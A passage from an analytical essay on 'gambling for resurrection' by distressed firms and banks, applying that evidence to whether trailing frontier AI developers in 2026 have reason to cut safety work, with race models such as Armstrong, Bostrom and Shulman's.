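Lenders also have powers that a rival lacks. They can refuse to lend, charge more interest or insist on covenants, which are promises in the loan agreement, such as keeping total debt below four times annual earnings. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can usually demand early repayment, and can use that threat to influence how the company invests. The two sides can also bargain. If the creditors in the example let the shareholders keep £25 million in return for taking the safe course, the creditors receive £65 million instead of an expected £58 million, and the shareholders receive £25 million instead of an expected £18 million.

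Jensen and Meckling recognised that their argument is weaker when a company expects to borrow again. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2015) quotes their point that a manager with a reputation for exploiting lenders will get worse terms in future. Managers also have careers, which limited liability doesn't protect. A manager with few shares would receive little of the £18 million but would have a 70% chance of presiding over a much bigger failure.

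### Investment when the future is uncertain

Firms usually have good reason to invest less when the future is uncertain. Suppose a factory costs £100 million and next year will be worth either £150 million or £70 million, with equal probability. Building it now brings an average profit of £10 million. Waiting a year and building only if the factory is worth £150 million brings an average of £25 million, ignoring the cost of the delay. If the two possible values were £115 million and £105 million, the firm would gain nothing by waiting.

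The shareholders of a company deep in debt may want to build a factory at once rather than wait. If the factory turns out badly, the creditors bear much of the loss, and the company may not survive long enough to benefit from waiting. *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) tested this idea with 40 years of data. It found that higher volatility raised investment by distressed firms, although volatility is usually expected to lower investment. Distressed firms' investments in uncertain times also generated less value.

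The second finding matters because risky investment harms creditors only if it lowers the value of what they can recover or makes repayment less likely. But Eisdorfer's test measures when firms invest, and a firm that spends more in a volatile year hasn't necessarily chosen riskier projects.

The result also depends on the method. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2013), in *Can investors restrict managerial investment behavior in distressed firms?*, repeated the test with different samples, measures of investment and volatility, control variables and statistical techniques. Fewer than half of these versions showed the predicted contrast between healthy and distressed firms.

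A company can also gamble by buying risky financial assets. Chen and Duchin examined the financial assets of non-financial companies and reported that distressed companies invested more in risky ones. Such assets are easier to buy than a factory, so they suit a company that needs to make money quickly.

### The savings and loan crisis

The best-known case of gambling for resurrection is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s. Savings and loan associations took deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers. The government insured the deposits, so savers had little reason to worry about how an association used their money.

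Deposit insurance removes some of the pressure creditors would otherwise apply. If the £100 million debt in the example consists of insured deposits, the depositors get all their money back whether or not the company gambles. An insolvent bank can therefore keep attracting money for new bets by offering savers a slightly better rate, unless a regulator stops it. The insurer pays the shortfall, which is £10 million if the company takes the safe course and an average of £42 million if it gambles.

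Benston and Kaufman described insolvent savings and loan associations gambling to survive, according to *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019). These "zombie" associations paid above-market rates on deposits and charged below-market rates on loans, which made it hard for solvent competitors to earn a profit. Aretz and colleagues cite two 1997 studies by Esty. One found that savings and loan associations increased the risk of their assets, and the other supported this with a case study.

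Owners may also lend recklessly to take money out of a failing institution rather than to save it. Akerlof and Romer's 1993 paper *Looting* argued that the owners of an insolvent institution may do better this way, leaving the government to pay its debts. Unlike owners gambling on survival, they don't need the investments to succeed, only to look profitable for long enough to pay out dividends or bonuses. Failed gambles and looting both leave behind failed institutions with bad loans, so the losses from the crisis don't show how many owners were trying to save their businesses.

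### Oil companies that chose safer wells

Early research on industrial companies found little sign of gambling. In 1998, Andrade and Kaplan studied 31 financially distressed companies and, according to Gilje, found no evidence that the companies made large or unusually risky investments or acquisitions. But the sample was small, and outsiders often can't tell how risky an investment was when the company made it.

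Gilje avoided this difficulty by studying oil and gas companies, which must report how much they spend on two kinds of drilling. An exploratory well looks for a new field or reservoir, while a development well taps one the company already knows to be productive. The companies in his sample drilled 12,574 exploratory wells, of which 26.4% failed, and 88,277 development wells, of which 4.3% failed. Returns from exploration varied widely. In 27% of cases, a company's discoveries in a year were worth less than it spent on exploration, and in 13% they were worth at least ten times what it spent.

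Gilje studied the reports of 184 American oil and gas companies from 1997 to 2010 and found that they took less risk when in distress. Gambling should be especially attractive to distressed firms in this industry, because a well takes one to a few months to drill and a big discovery could rescue a company quickly. On average, companies devoted 32% of their investment to exploration and other high-risk spending. That share was about seven percentage points lower in the quarter of observations with the most debt, after Gilje accounted for lasting differences between companies. Companies also cut the share by nearly eight points in the year before bankruptcy, although only 16 went bankrupt.

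High debt might be a result of cautious drilling rather than its cause, because a bank may lend more to a company that plans to avoid risk. To rule this out, Gilje used two unexpected falls in energy prices. In January 1998, futures contracts implied that oil would cost $18.56 a barrel in December, but the price fell to $11.35. In January 2008, they implied a December price of $94.05, but the price fell to $41.12. Natural gas prices fell by less, so the damage to each company depended on its mix of oil and gas.

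The study compared the companies whose finances suffered most with others that had similar debts before the price fell. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the first group and from 4% to 18% in the second. The first group then cut its high-risk share relative to the second, by about three-quarters of the average company's share. Both groups invested similar amounts in total afterwards, so the cut was not simply due to a lack of money for exploration.

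A company near bankruptcy could also gamble by moving its pension fund into shares, knowing that a government insurer would cover much of any shortfall if the company failed. According to Gilje, Rauh found in 2009 that companies took less risk with their pension funds as their finances worsened. Neither study found covenants that banned the risky choice, so the companies had other reasons to avoid it.

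### Banks that shrank

Ben-David and colleagues tested whether gambling for resurrection is typical of distressed banks. They used quarterly reports from 15,915 American commercial banks for 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 for 2005 to 2014. Each period included a banking crisis.

A bank counted as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth both for equity (assets minus debts) as a share of assets and for the number of standard deviations of losses needed to wipe out that equity. Only 3% to 4% of observations met both conditions. These banks' chance of failing within three years was 18 to 19 percentage points higher than that of comparable banks, while the average chance for all banks was about 2%.

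The distressed banks shrank and cut their dividends, whereas a bank that wants to gamble should attract more deposits, make more loans and keep paying dividends while it can. Compared with other banks, the distressed banks' assets fell by 8.2% over the next year in the first period, their loans by 8.7% and their workforce by 7.0%. They also offered lower interest rates on deposits. The results for the second period were similar. They cut dividends by 26% in the first period and 30% in the second.

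Between these two periods, Congress passed a 1991 law that required regulators to step in early when a bank's equity fell too low, partly to prevent gambling. Distressed banks behaved much the same before and after the law, so Ben-David and colleagues conclude that regulation was not the only restraint. They suggest that a bank known to be gambling would struggle to keep its customers and trading partners, and that its managers would damage their reputations. But regulators could already order a bank to stop paying dividends in the first period, so the comparison is between weaker and stronger regulation.

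The evidence that distressed banks shrank is stronger than the evidence that they chose safer assets. Ben-David and colleagues found that earnings became less volatile after a bank entered distress, but they had selected banks partly for having volatile recent earnings. Volatility would probably have fallen somewhat even if managers had done nothing, as with the sorting bias in mutual fund studies. The fall in risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily, avoids this problem, but this measure is available only for the second period and fell partly because the banks were shrinking.

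Banks that received money from the government's 2008 rescue programme may have been an exception. Distressed banks that got the money built equity faster than those that didn't, but the share of their loans that borrowers were repaying on time fell relative to the other distressed banks. This could mean that they took more risk with new loans, or that the government had rescued banks whose existing loans were about to go bad.

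Average risk-taking can also fall while a minority of banks gamble. If 90 of 100 distressed banks cut their risky assets by 10% and the other ten increased theirs by 30%, the average would fall by 6%. Ben-David and colleagues accept that some banks probably gambled. Their sample also consists of commercial banks, so it doesn't directly test Esty's finding about savings and loan associations. The conclusion is the same in the abstract of the paper's online entry, which they last revised in December 2025. They word it more narrowly in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), which says that the incentive to gamble does not dominate "on average".

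Ben-David and colleagues summarise studies of other countries and institutions, whose findings are also mixed. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that banks tended to choose riskier assets after their share prices slumped. After the financial turmoil of August 2007, Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers, which Baldursson and Portes regard as gambling for resurrection. But American insurers that suffered heavy losses in the financial crisis reduced their risk. In Italy, about a third of the banks whose profits had collapsed later recovered, and they were the ones that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

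### Companies hit by hurricanes

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all distressed firms alike. Aretz and colleagues separated moderately distressed firms from highly distressed ones and found that only the moderately distressed firms took more risk.

It is hard to tell whether distress leads to risk-taking or risk-taking leads to distress. Aretz and colleagues found that companies in poor financial health later moved into riskier businesses, but also that companies became more likely to default after moving into riskier businesses. They therefore studied distress caused by hurricanes, which managers can neither choose nor predict. Only about half of the companies seriously exposed to hurricanes insure against them, so a hurricane can do lasting damage to a company's finances.

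One study compared 178 American companies headquartered in counties hit by a hurricane between 1991 and 2011 with companies elsewhere. The average estimated probability of default in the first group rose from 7.5% in the month before the hurricane to a peak of 14.3% nine months after it. In the comparison group, it rose from 6.3% to 8.3% over the same period.

To measure risk, the researchers treated each company as a collection of businesses, such as a food business and an oil business. They estimated each industry's volatility from the share prices of specialist companies in that industry and kept it fixed over time, so a company's measured risk could change only if its mix of businesses changed. Because a hurricane could change that mix by destroying buildings, without any decision by the managers, they also calculated the risk of each year's new investment separately.

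They then sorted companies by their estimated probability of default before the hurricane. They classed the safest 60% as healthy, the next 30% as moderately distressed and the riskiest 10% as highly distressed. In the full sample, the average probability of default was close to zero for the healthy companies, about 6% for the moderately distressed and 53% for the highly distressed.

A hurricane can change a company's plans for reasons unrelated to debt, such as lost customers, so Aretz and colleagues subtracted the change in risk among healthy companies, which had little reason to gamble. After a hurricane, the risk of moderately distressed companies rose by 0.92 percentage points more than that of healthy ones. Among companies that had escaped the hurricane, the same difference was 0.04 points. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.88 points to distress.

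The table shows the effects after they accounted for company size and other factors.

| Companies | Change in risk of the whole company | Change in risk of new investment |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately distressed | +0.86 points | +1.24 points |
| Highly distressed | −1.13 points | −0.58 points (not statistically significant) |

These changes are small compared with the average risk of about 30%, but large companies rarely change their mix of businesses much in so short a time. The increase among moderately distressed companies was bigger than at least 90% of the changes in the full sample. These companies became about 12 percentage points more likely to switch their main business to another industry. They also closed an average of one business for every five companies, and closing a business can be quicker than opening one.

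The moderately distressed companies seem to have harmed their creditors as well as taking more risk. They moved new investment into industries with poorer growth prospects, judging by the stock-market value of companies that specialize in those industries, while highly distressed companies moved into industries with better prospects. Without a hurricane, moderately distressed companies were ten percentage points less likely than highly distressed ones to fail over the next ten years, but after a hurricane they were six points more likely to.

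This pattern contradicts the simple theory, in which shareholders gamble most when they have nothing left to lose. A graph of risk-taking against distress would be an inverted U, like the one for weightlifters. But the managers of a highly distressed company may no longer be free to choose how much risk to take, whereas a weightlifter who is far behind still chooses what weight to attempt.

### How creditors stop a gamble

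The companies closest to default had often broken covenants, which gave their lenders a say in what they did next. Aretz and colleagues found that such breaches were much less common among moderately distressed companies. Within that group, companies that had kept to their covenants took more risk after a hurricane, while those that had broken them, and whose lenders could therefore intervene, took less.

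The evidence comes from small groups. If the 178 companies were spread across the three categories in the same proportions as the full sample, about 53 would be moderately distressed and about 18 highly distressed. Fewer still would be both moderately distressed and in breach of covenants. Those companies may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their choices, since covenant breaches weren't randomly assigned.

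Gilje found a similar pattern among oil companies. The cuts in exploration were clearest at companies that had more or tighter covenants before prices fell, and at those with more bank debt or loans due sooner. The covenants did not mention exploration, but a bank with the right to demand repayment can still object to a risky well, and a company that will soon need to renew a loan has reason to listen.

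Lenders can act only if they know that a company is in trouble, and the same would be true of regulators or investors trying to restrain an AI developer. Pryshchepa and colleagues tested this with 1,610 American companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1983 and 2009. They measured how distressed a company really was by the number of years left before bankruptcy, and how distressed it looked at the time by its Altman Z-score, a widely used warning sign that combines five financial ratios. Two years before filing, 49% of the companies still looked safe on this score, and one year before filing, 38% did.

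They then repeated Eisdorfer's test on companies that looked distressed and companies that didn't. In every version of the test, companies that were heading for bankruptcy but still looked healthy invested more when markets were volatile, while those that already looked distressed never did. Stock-market analysts had also given much better recommendations to the companies that looked healthy, which suggests that the market, like the formula, had missed their distress. These companies needed as much outside money as other distressed companies but were less likely to have covenants limiting their investment. The researchers found similar results in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

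One weakness of this test is that it identifies distressed companies by their later bankruptcy. A healthy company that made a reckless investment in a volatile year and went bankrupt five years later would count as a distressed company that gambled, even though the gamble caused the distress. The hurricane study doesn't have this problem, because it sorted companies by their condition before the hurricane.

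A legal duty to creditors may have a similar effect to a covenant. Becker and Strömberg studied a change in American law that required managers of companies near insolvency to consider creditors' interests. Aretz and colleagues report that the share prices and profits of distressed companies became less volatile afterwards. The same happened at healthy companies, which the change should hardly have affected, so something else may have caused the decline. Favara and colleagues found that after bankruptcy reforms that made gambling less attractive, share-price volatility fell at distressed companies relative to healthy ones.

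## Is frontier AI a winner-take-all contest?

A trailing AI developer has more to gain from a gamble when first place is worth much more than second. In late 2026 the contest was not winner-take-all. The lead changed often, and trailing companies still found customers. The contest could become winner-take-all if AI speeds up AI research so much that one developer pulls away from the rest.

### Who leads and who trails

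Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to O'Shei (2026) in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. Anthropic had launched it alongside Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two days before O'Shei's report (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

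The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score. The highest score so far is 174, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Globaia. Epoch AI uses the index to compare closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months.

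No company is ahead on everything. The table shows scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's scores in the first two rows are for Fable 5.2, and its score in the third is for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
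| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Some followers are even closer on office work. Artificial Analysis has judges compare pairs of finished documents and converts their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In a ranking of models released up to October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means judges would prefer the leader's work 51.4% of the time. The margins of error are about 25 points, so any of the three could be the best.

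These rankings leave out models that developers keep for their own use. By October, Anthropic had finished training an internal model newer than the one it released as Fable 5.2. A rival that looks only at public scores may therefore underestimate how far behind it is.

### How a small lead could last

Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build better ones, which then speed up the next round of research. A developer that starts this process first could turn a small lead into a large one.

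Suppose two developers progress at the same rate, and the leader is four months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. The follower reaches the same point four months later. In those four months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eight, so its lead in capability doubles. If better AI keeps speeding up research, the gap keeps growing.

However, the follower still reaches each milestone only four months after the leader. The process alone can decide the contest only if the leader can use those four months to do something the follower can't undo, or can hold the follower back. The leader might use its extra revenue to buy scarce computing power, or keep its best models to itself. If the follower can rent the leader's models, it can use them to speed up its own research and may close the gap.

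A lasting lead could also bring power outside the AI market. A developer with by far the best systems for science or cyberattacks could enter other industries, or become indispensable to a government. Anthropic already decides which organisations may use Mythos 5.2 for advanced work in cybersecurity and biology. This restriction is a safety measure, but if Anthropic had no close rivals, it would also give the company considerable power over who benefits.

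### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their conclusions that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

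METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Each year, a rival still improving at the old rate would fall further behind Anthropic by about 11 months of progress at that rate. But METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings don't show whether rivals have sped up as much.

The estimate also depends on method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The drop may reflect Anthropic partly catching up with rivals.

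Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

Employees report far larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its imprecise questions.

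Even if employees are right about their own productivity, research overall may speed up much less. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, argues that work other than coding can limit the benefit of faster coding. For example, if half of a project's time is spent deciding what to test and interpreting results, and AI speeds up neither, even instant coding can only halve the total time.

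METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Employees told the researchers that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, which suggests it doesn't expect full automation immediately either.

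People who have seen the same findings disagree about their importance. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it did not declare that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The evidence supports a real acceleration at Anthropic, but it is too early to tell whether the company is becoming impossible to catch.

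### How often the lead changes

No developer has kept a long lead since GPT-4. OpenAI's model held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The record then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time a model held the record was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4 was just over three months.

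That count includes times a company replaced its own model, so it overstates how often companies overtook each other. By Globaia's count, the leading company changed 12 times up to the record of 174. If the first change was in February 2024, the leading company has changed about once every two to three months.

The leading models also score close together on the Artificial Analysis index. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 50 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Artificial Analysis (2026) concluded that there was "no consolidation of the race in 2025".

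DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business if the best model's advantage over the pack has shrunk from 26% to 6%. But the percentages are misleading because the ECI has no natural zero. On a score of 174, 6% is about 10 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models may also be further behind than they appear from their benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this.

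Frequent changes of lead show that a laggard can catch up by ordinary means, which weakens its reason to gamble. But they don't show whether one developer will eventually take the whole prize. The lead in a marathon can change many times and one runner still wins. Most of the changes of lead in AI also came before AI contributed much to research, so they are a weaker guide to what happens if it takes over most of that work.

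### Who earns the money

More than one developer has grown quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. He also considers what will happen once Anthropic earns most of the revenue of the companies he compares, which exclude Google's Gemini business. Rewards could become more concentrated even while all of these companies grow. The leader can also extend its lead by spending its additional revenue on computing power.

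Anthropic's history shows that a company can start far behind and still succeed. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic first took the ECI lead early in 2024, but most of this revenue came well after that, and after rivals had overtaken it.

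Newer models quickly attract most of the spending. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That pattern could help a trailing developer that produces a better model, but many of these customers may have moved from one Claude model to the next, so the figure doesn't show how readily they would change supplier.

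Low-priced models from trailing developers have also attracted many users. Open-weight models processed more than half of the text on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic, the leader, still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. If it handled less than half of the text, it earned at least nearly twice as much per unit of text as the other suppliers did on average. Other markets may differ.

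The best model is expensive, which leaves room for cheaper ones. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task when Artificial Analysis tested it. He expects businesses to send it only the tasks that faster and cheaper models can't do. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. Competition also limits what leaders can charge. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a larger cut in July.

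### What a laggard expects to win

A trailing developer acts on the prize it expects, which may be very different from the rewards so far. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that first place will be worth £1,000 billion and second place nothing. In the remaining 90% of cases, it expects first place to be worth £120 billion and second place £100 billion. On average, first place is then worth £118 billion more than second, and £100 billion of that difference comes from the 10% case.

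A small chance of a decisive lead can therefore be a laggard's main reason to take risks. But a developer that is sure nobody can keep a lead has little reason to gamble, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

Anthropic's statements to investors support both views of the contest. On 26 October, the company filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads it as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. But Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow, which would make a lead worth less.

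Prospectuses are imperfect evidence of what managers believe, because companies routinely list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, makes this point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic's secrecy about its research is better evidence, because the company keeps it up despite an acknowledged drawback. Co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that removing so much from METR's report made the findings harder to check. He defended the decision on the grounds that the details were "commercially sensitive" and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that a faster race would be more dangerous, so the secrecy may reflect concern about safety as well as a wish to protect a lead. Either way, Anthropic seems to believe that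 rivals could copy at least part of what is speeding it up.

Secrecy can also make rivals misjudge the contest. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A rival that believed the report may have felt less pressure than one that guessed the actual pace.

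### What losing would cost different developers

A developer that sells only AI has more to lose by falling behind than a division of a profitable company does. Anthropic is currently a leader, but it would be financially exposed if it fell behind. Substantially all of its revenue comes from AI, and since late 2025 it has committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whether or not its models keep selling. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026.

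Anthropic could survive a bad year. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was only $693 million. But the cash would cover less than a third of those commitments. If Anthropic missed a generation of models and lost customers, it could resemble the indebted companies in the previous section, with its suppliers bearing part of the loss from a failed gamble.

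A start-up that depends on new funding has less time. Even for Anthropic, some investors cut their valuations from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing its financial details, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Other companies were postponing their stock-market listings because markets were unsettled. A start-up about to run out of money might gamble for resurrection by taking a risk that could impress investors.

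Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising revenue. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models, so it would share in the reward if Anthropic won. Neither company needs to win to survive, although the managers of a failing AI division might still fear for their jobs, like the managers of trailing funds. A rich parent company can also fund larger gambles than a start-up can, so being less desperate does not necessarily make it more careful.

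SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, also earns money by renting computing power to a rival, Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion under deals running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once all the capacity is available, the payments will be about $3.1 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. SpaceXAI would receive this money even if Grok fell further behind, as long as Anthropic could pay.

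A failed gamble would threaten some of these consolation prizes more than others. An unsafe model could drive away a small developer's customers, but it would be less likely to end Google's advertising business or SpaceXAI's rental agreements.

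## What do models of AI races predict for the developer that is behind?

In models of AI races, a developer can go faster by taking less care, but no competitor gets its reward if there is a disaster. A developer that is behind often has more to gain from extra speed than the leader does and less to lose in a disaster. The models differ on whether the trailing developer cuts safety and whether its own system is the source of the danger.

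Suppose two developers compete under the bell-curve model used earlier. The one behind expects to finish 10 points behind, and luck has a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner receives 100 and the loser receives v, but a disaster leaves both with 0. Either developer can gain 5 points by cutting its safety work, which adds some chance of a disaster.

If v is 10, a laggard that keeps up its safety work has a 2.3% chance of winning and an expected reward of 12. If it cuts that work, its chance of winning rises to 15.9% and its expected reward doubles to 24, provided there is no disaster. The cut is therefore worthwhile unless it adds more than about a 50% chance of disaster. The leader already has an expected reward of 98, and cutting safety work would raise its chance of winning only from 97.7% to 99.9%, so it would accept at most about a 2% added chance of disaster. If v is 50, these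 limits fall to about 12% for the laggard and 1% for the leader.

These figures assume that each developer expects the other not to cut safety, that both know the gap and the danger, and that neither cares about harm to anyone else. They also assume that the added danger is the same whoever wins. If only the winner's system could cause a disaster, the laggard would accept an added danger of up to 77% when v is 10, because it would usually lose and its cut would then do no harm. Cutting safety doesn't change the standard deviation here, so the laggard does it to gain speed rather than to increase variance.

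A disaster would harm both developers, so the leader bears much of the risk that the laggard takes for its own gain. When v is 10, a laggard that cuts safety enough to add a 30% chance of disaster raises its own expected reward from 12 to 17 and lowers the leader's from 98 to 60.

The table shows the largest added chance of disaster that the laggard accepts at different gaps.

| Gap in points | Loser receives 0 | Loser receives 10 | Loser receives 50 |
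|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| 5 | 68% | 56% | 23% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% | 12% |
| 15 | 94% | 16% | 2% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% | 0.1% |

When the loser gets nothing, a developer with almost no chance of winning will accept almost any danger, like the shareholders of a company deep in debt. A consolation prize of just 10 is enough to reverse this. At a gap of 20 points, cutting safety barely improves the laggard's chance of winning, while a disaster would take away the consolation prize, which the laggard is otherwise almost sure to receive because any loser gets it.

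The leader may also cut safety in response. Suppose that v is 10 and each cut adds a 10% chance of disaster. The laggard cuts safety whether or not the leader does. The leader would not have cut first, but once its expected lead has shrunk to 5 points, it will accept up to a 12% added chance of disaster to restore that lead. Both therefore cut safety, the laggard's chance of winning returns to 2.3%, and the chance of disaster is 19%. Each developer is worse off than if neither had cut. If v is 50, only the laggard cuts safety, and if v is 60, neither does.

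### How a close follower makes the leader less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that a developer that is behind can make a race more dangerous even if it has no chance of winning. Much of the later work starts from this model, which a journal published in 2016.

Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that this AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

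When every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. Call the lead Δ and the leader's safety s. To overtake, the second team must reduce its safety to just below s − Δ. This would also be its chance of avoiding a disaster, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it, while staying second is worth (1 − e)s. It stays second if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

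The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e.

Suppose e is 0.9, equivalent to a consolation prize of 10 out of 100. A leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 22%, which leaves a 78% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4 it chooses 44%, and with a lead of 0.9 it takes every precaution. This is because a leader that is far ahead can slow down for safety and still finish first.

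The second team keeps its score just below the leader's, which stops the leader from being any safer. When the lead is 0.2, the second team does this by cutting its own safety to 2%. Its low safety can't cause a disaster, because it loses and never builds the AI. All the danger comes from the leader, which would have been completely safe if the second team had been far enough behind.

This result depends on the race involving no luck. In the bell-curve example, the laggard sometimes wins, and its own lack of care then matters. Even so, comparing the two teams' safety practices would reveal little about the danger in the model, because the less careful team is not the one that causes it.

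A larger consolation prize makes the leader safer, because the second team has less reason to overtake. If enmity e falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the safety level of a leader that is 0.2 ahead rises from 22% to 40%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to donate a share of its profits to good causes. If the winner donates half, and the teams value donated money half as much as money they keep, effective enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The leader's safety level then rises from 22% to 33%, although the losers receive no money.

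Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, the leader's average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1). A higher μ reduces the danger because winning then depends more on capability and less on cutting safety.

The table shows what the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues predict when teams know no one's capabilities (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

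| Maximum capability | Teams | Consolation prize | Disaster if teams know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones take fewer precautions. With two teams and e at 0.9, for example, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 26%, and one with 0.25 chooses 13%. The stronger team still wins, so the outcome is most dangerous when every team is weak.

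Learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the danger of a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states with unequal capabilities racing to introduce a dangerous military technology. A state that learns its rivals' capabilities may compete less if the gap is wide, or cut safety drastically if it is narrow. On balance, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information in their model, unless a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

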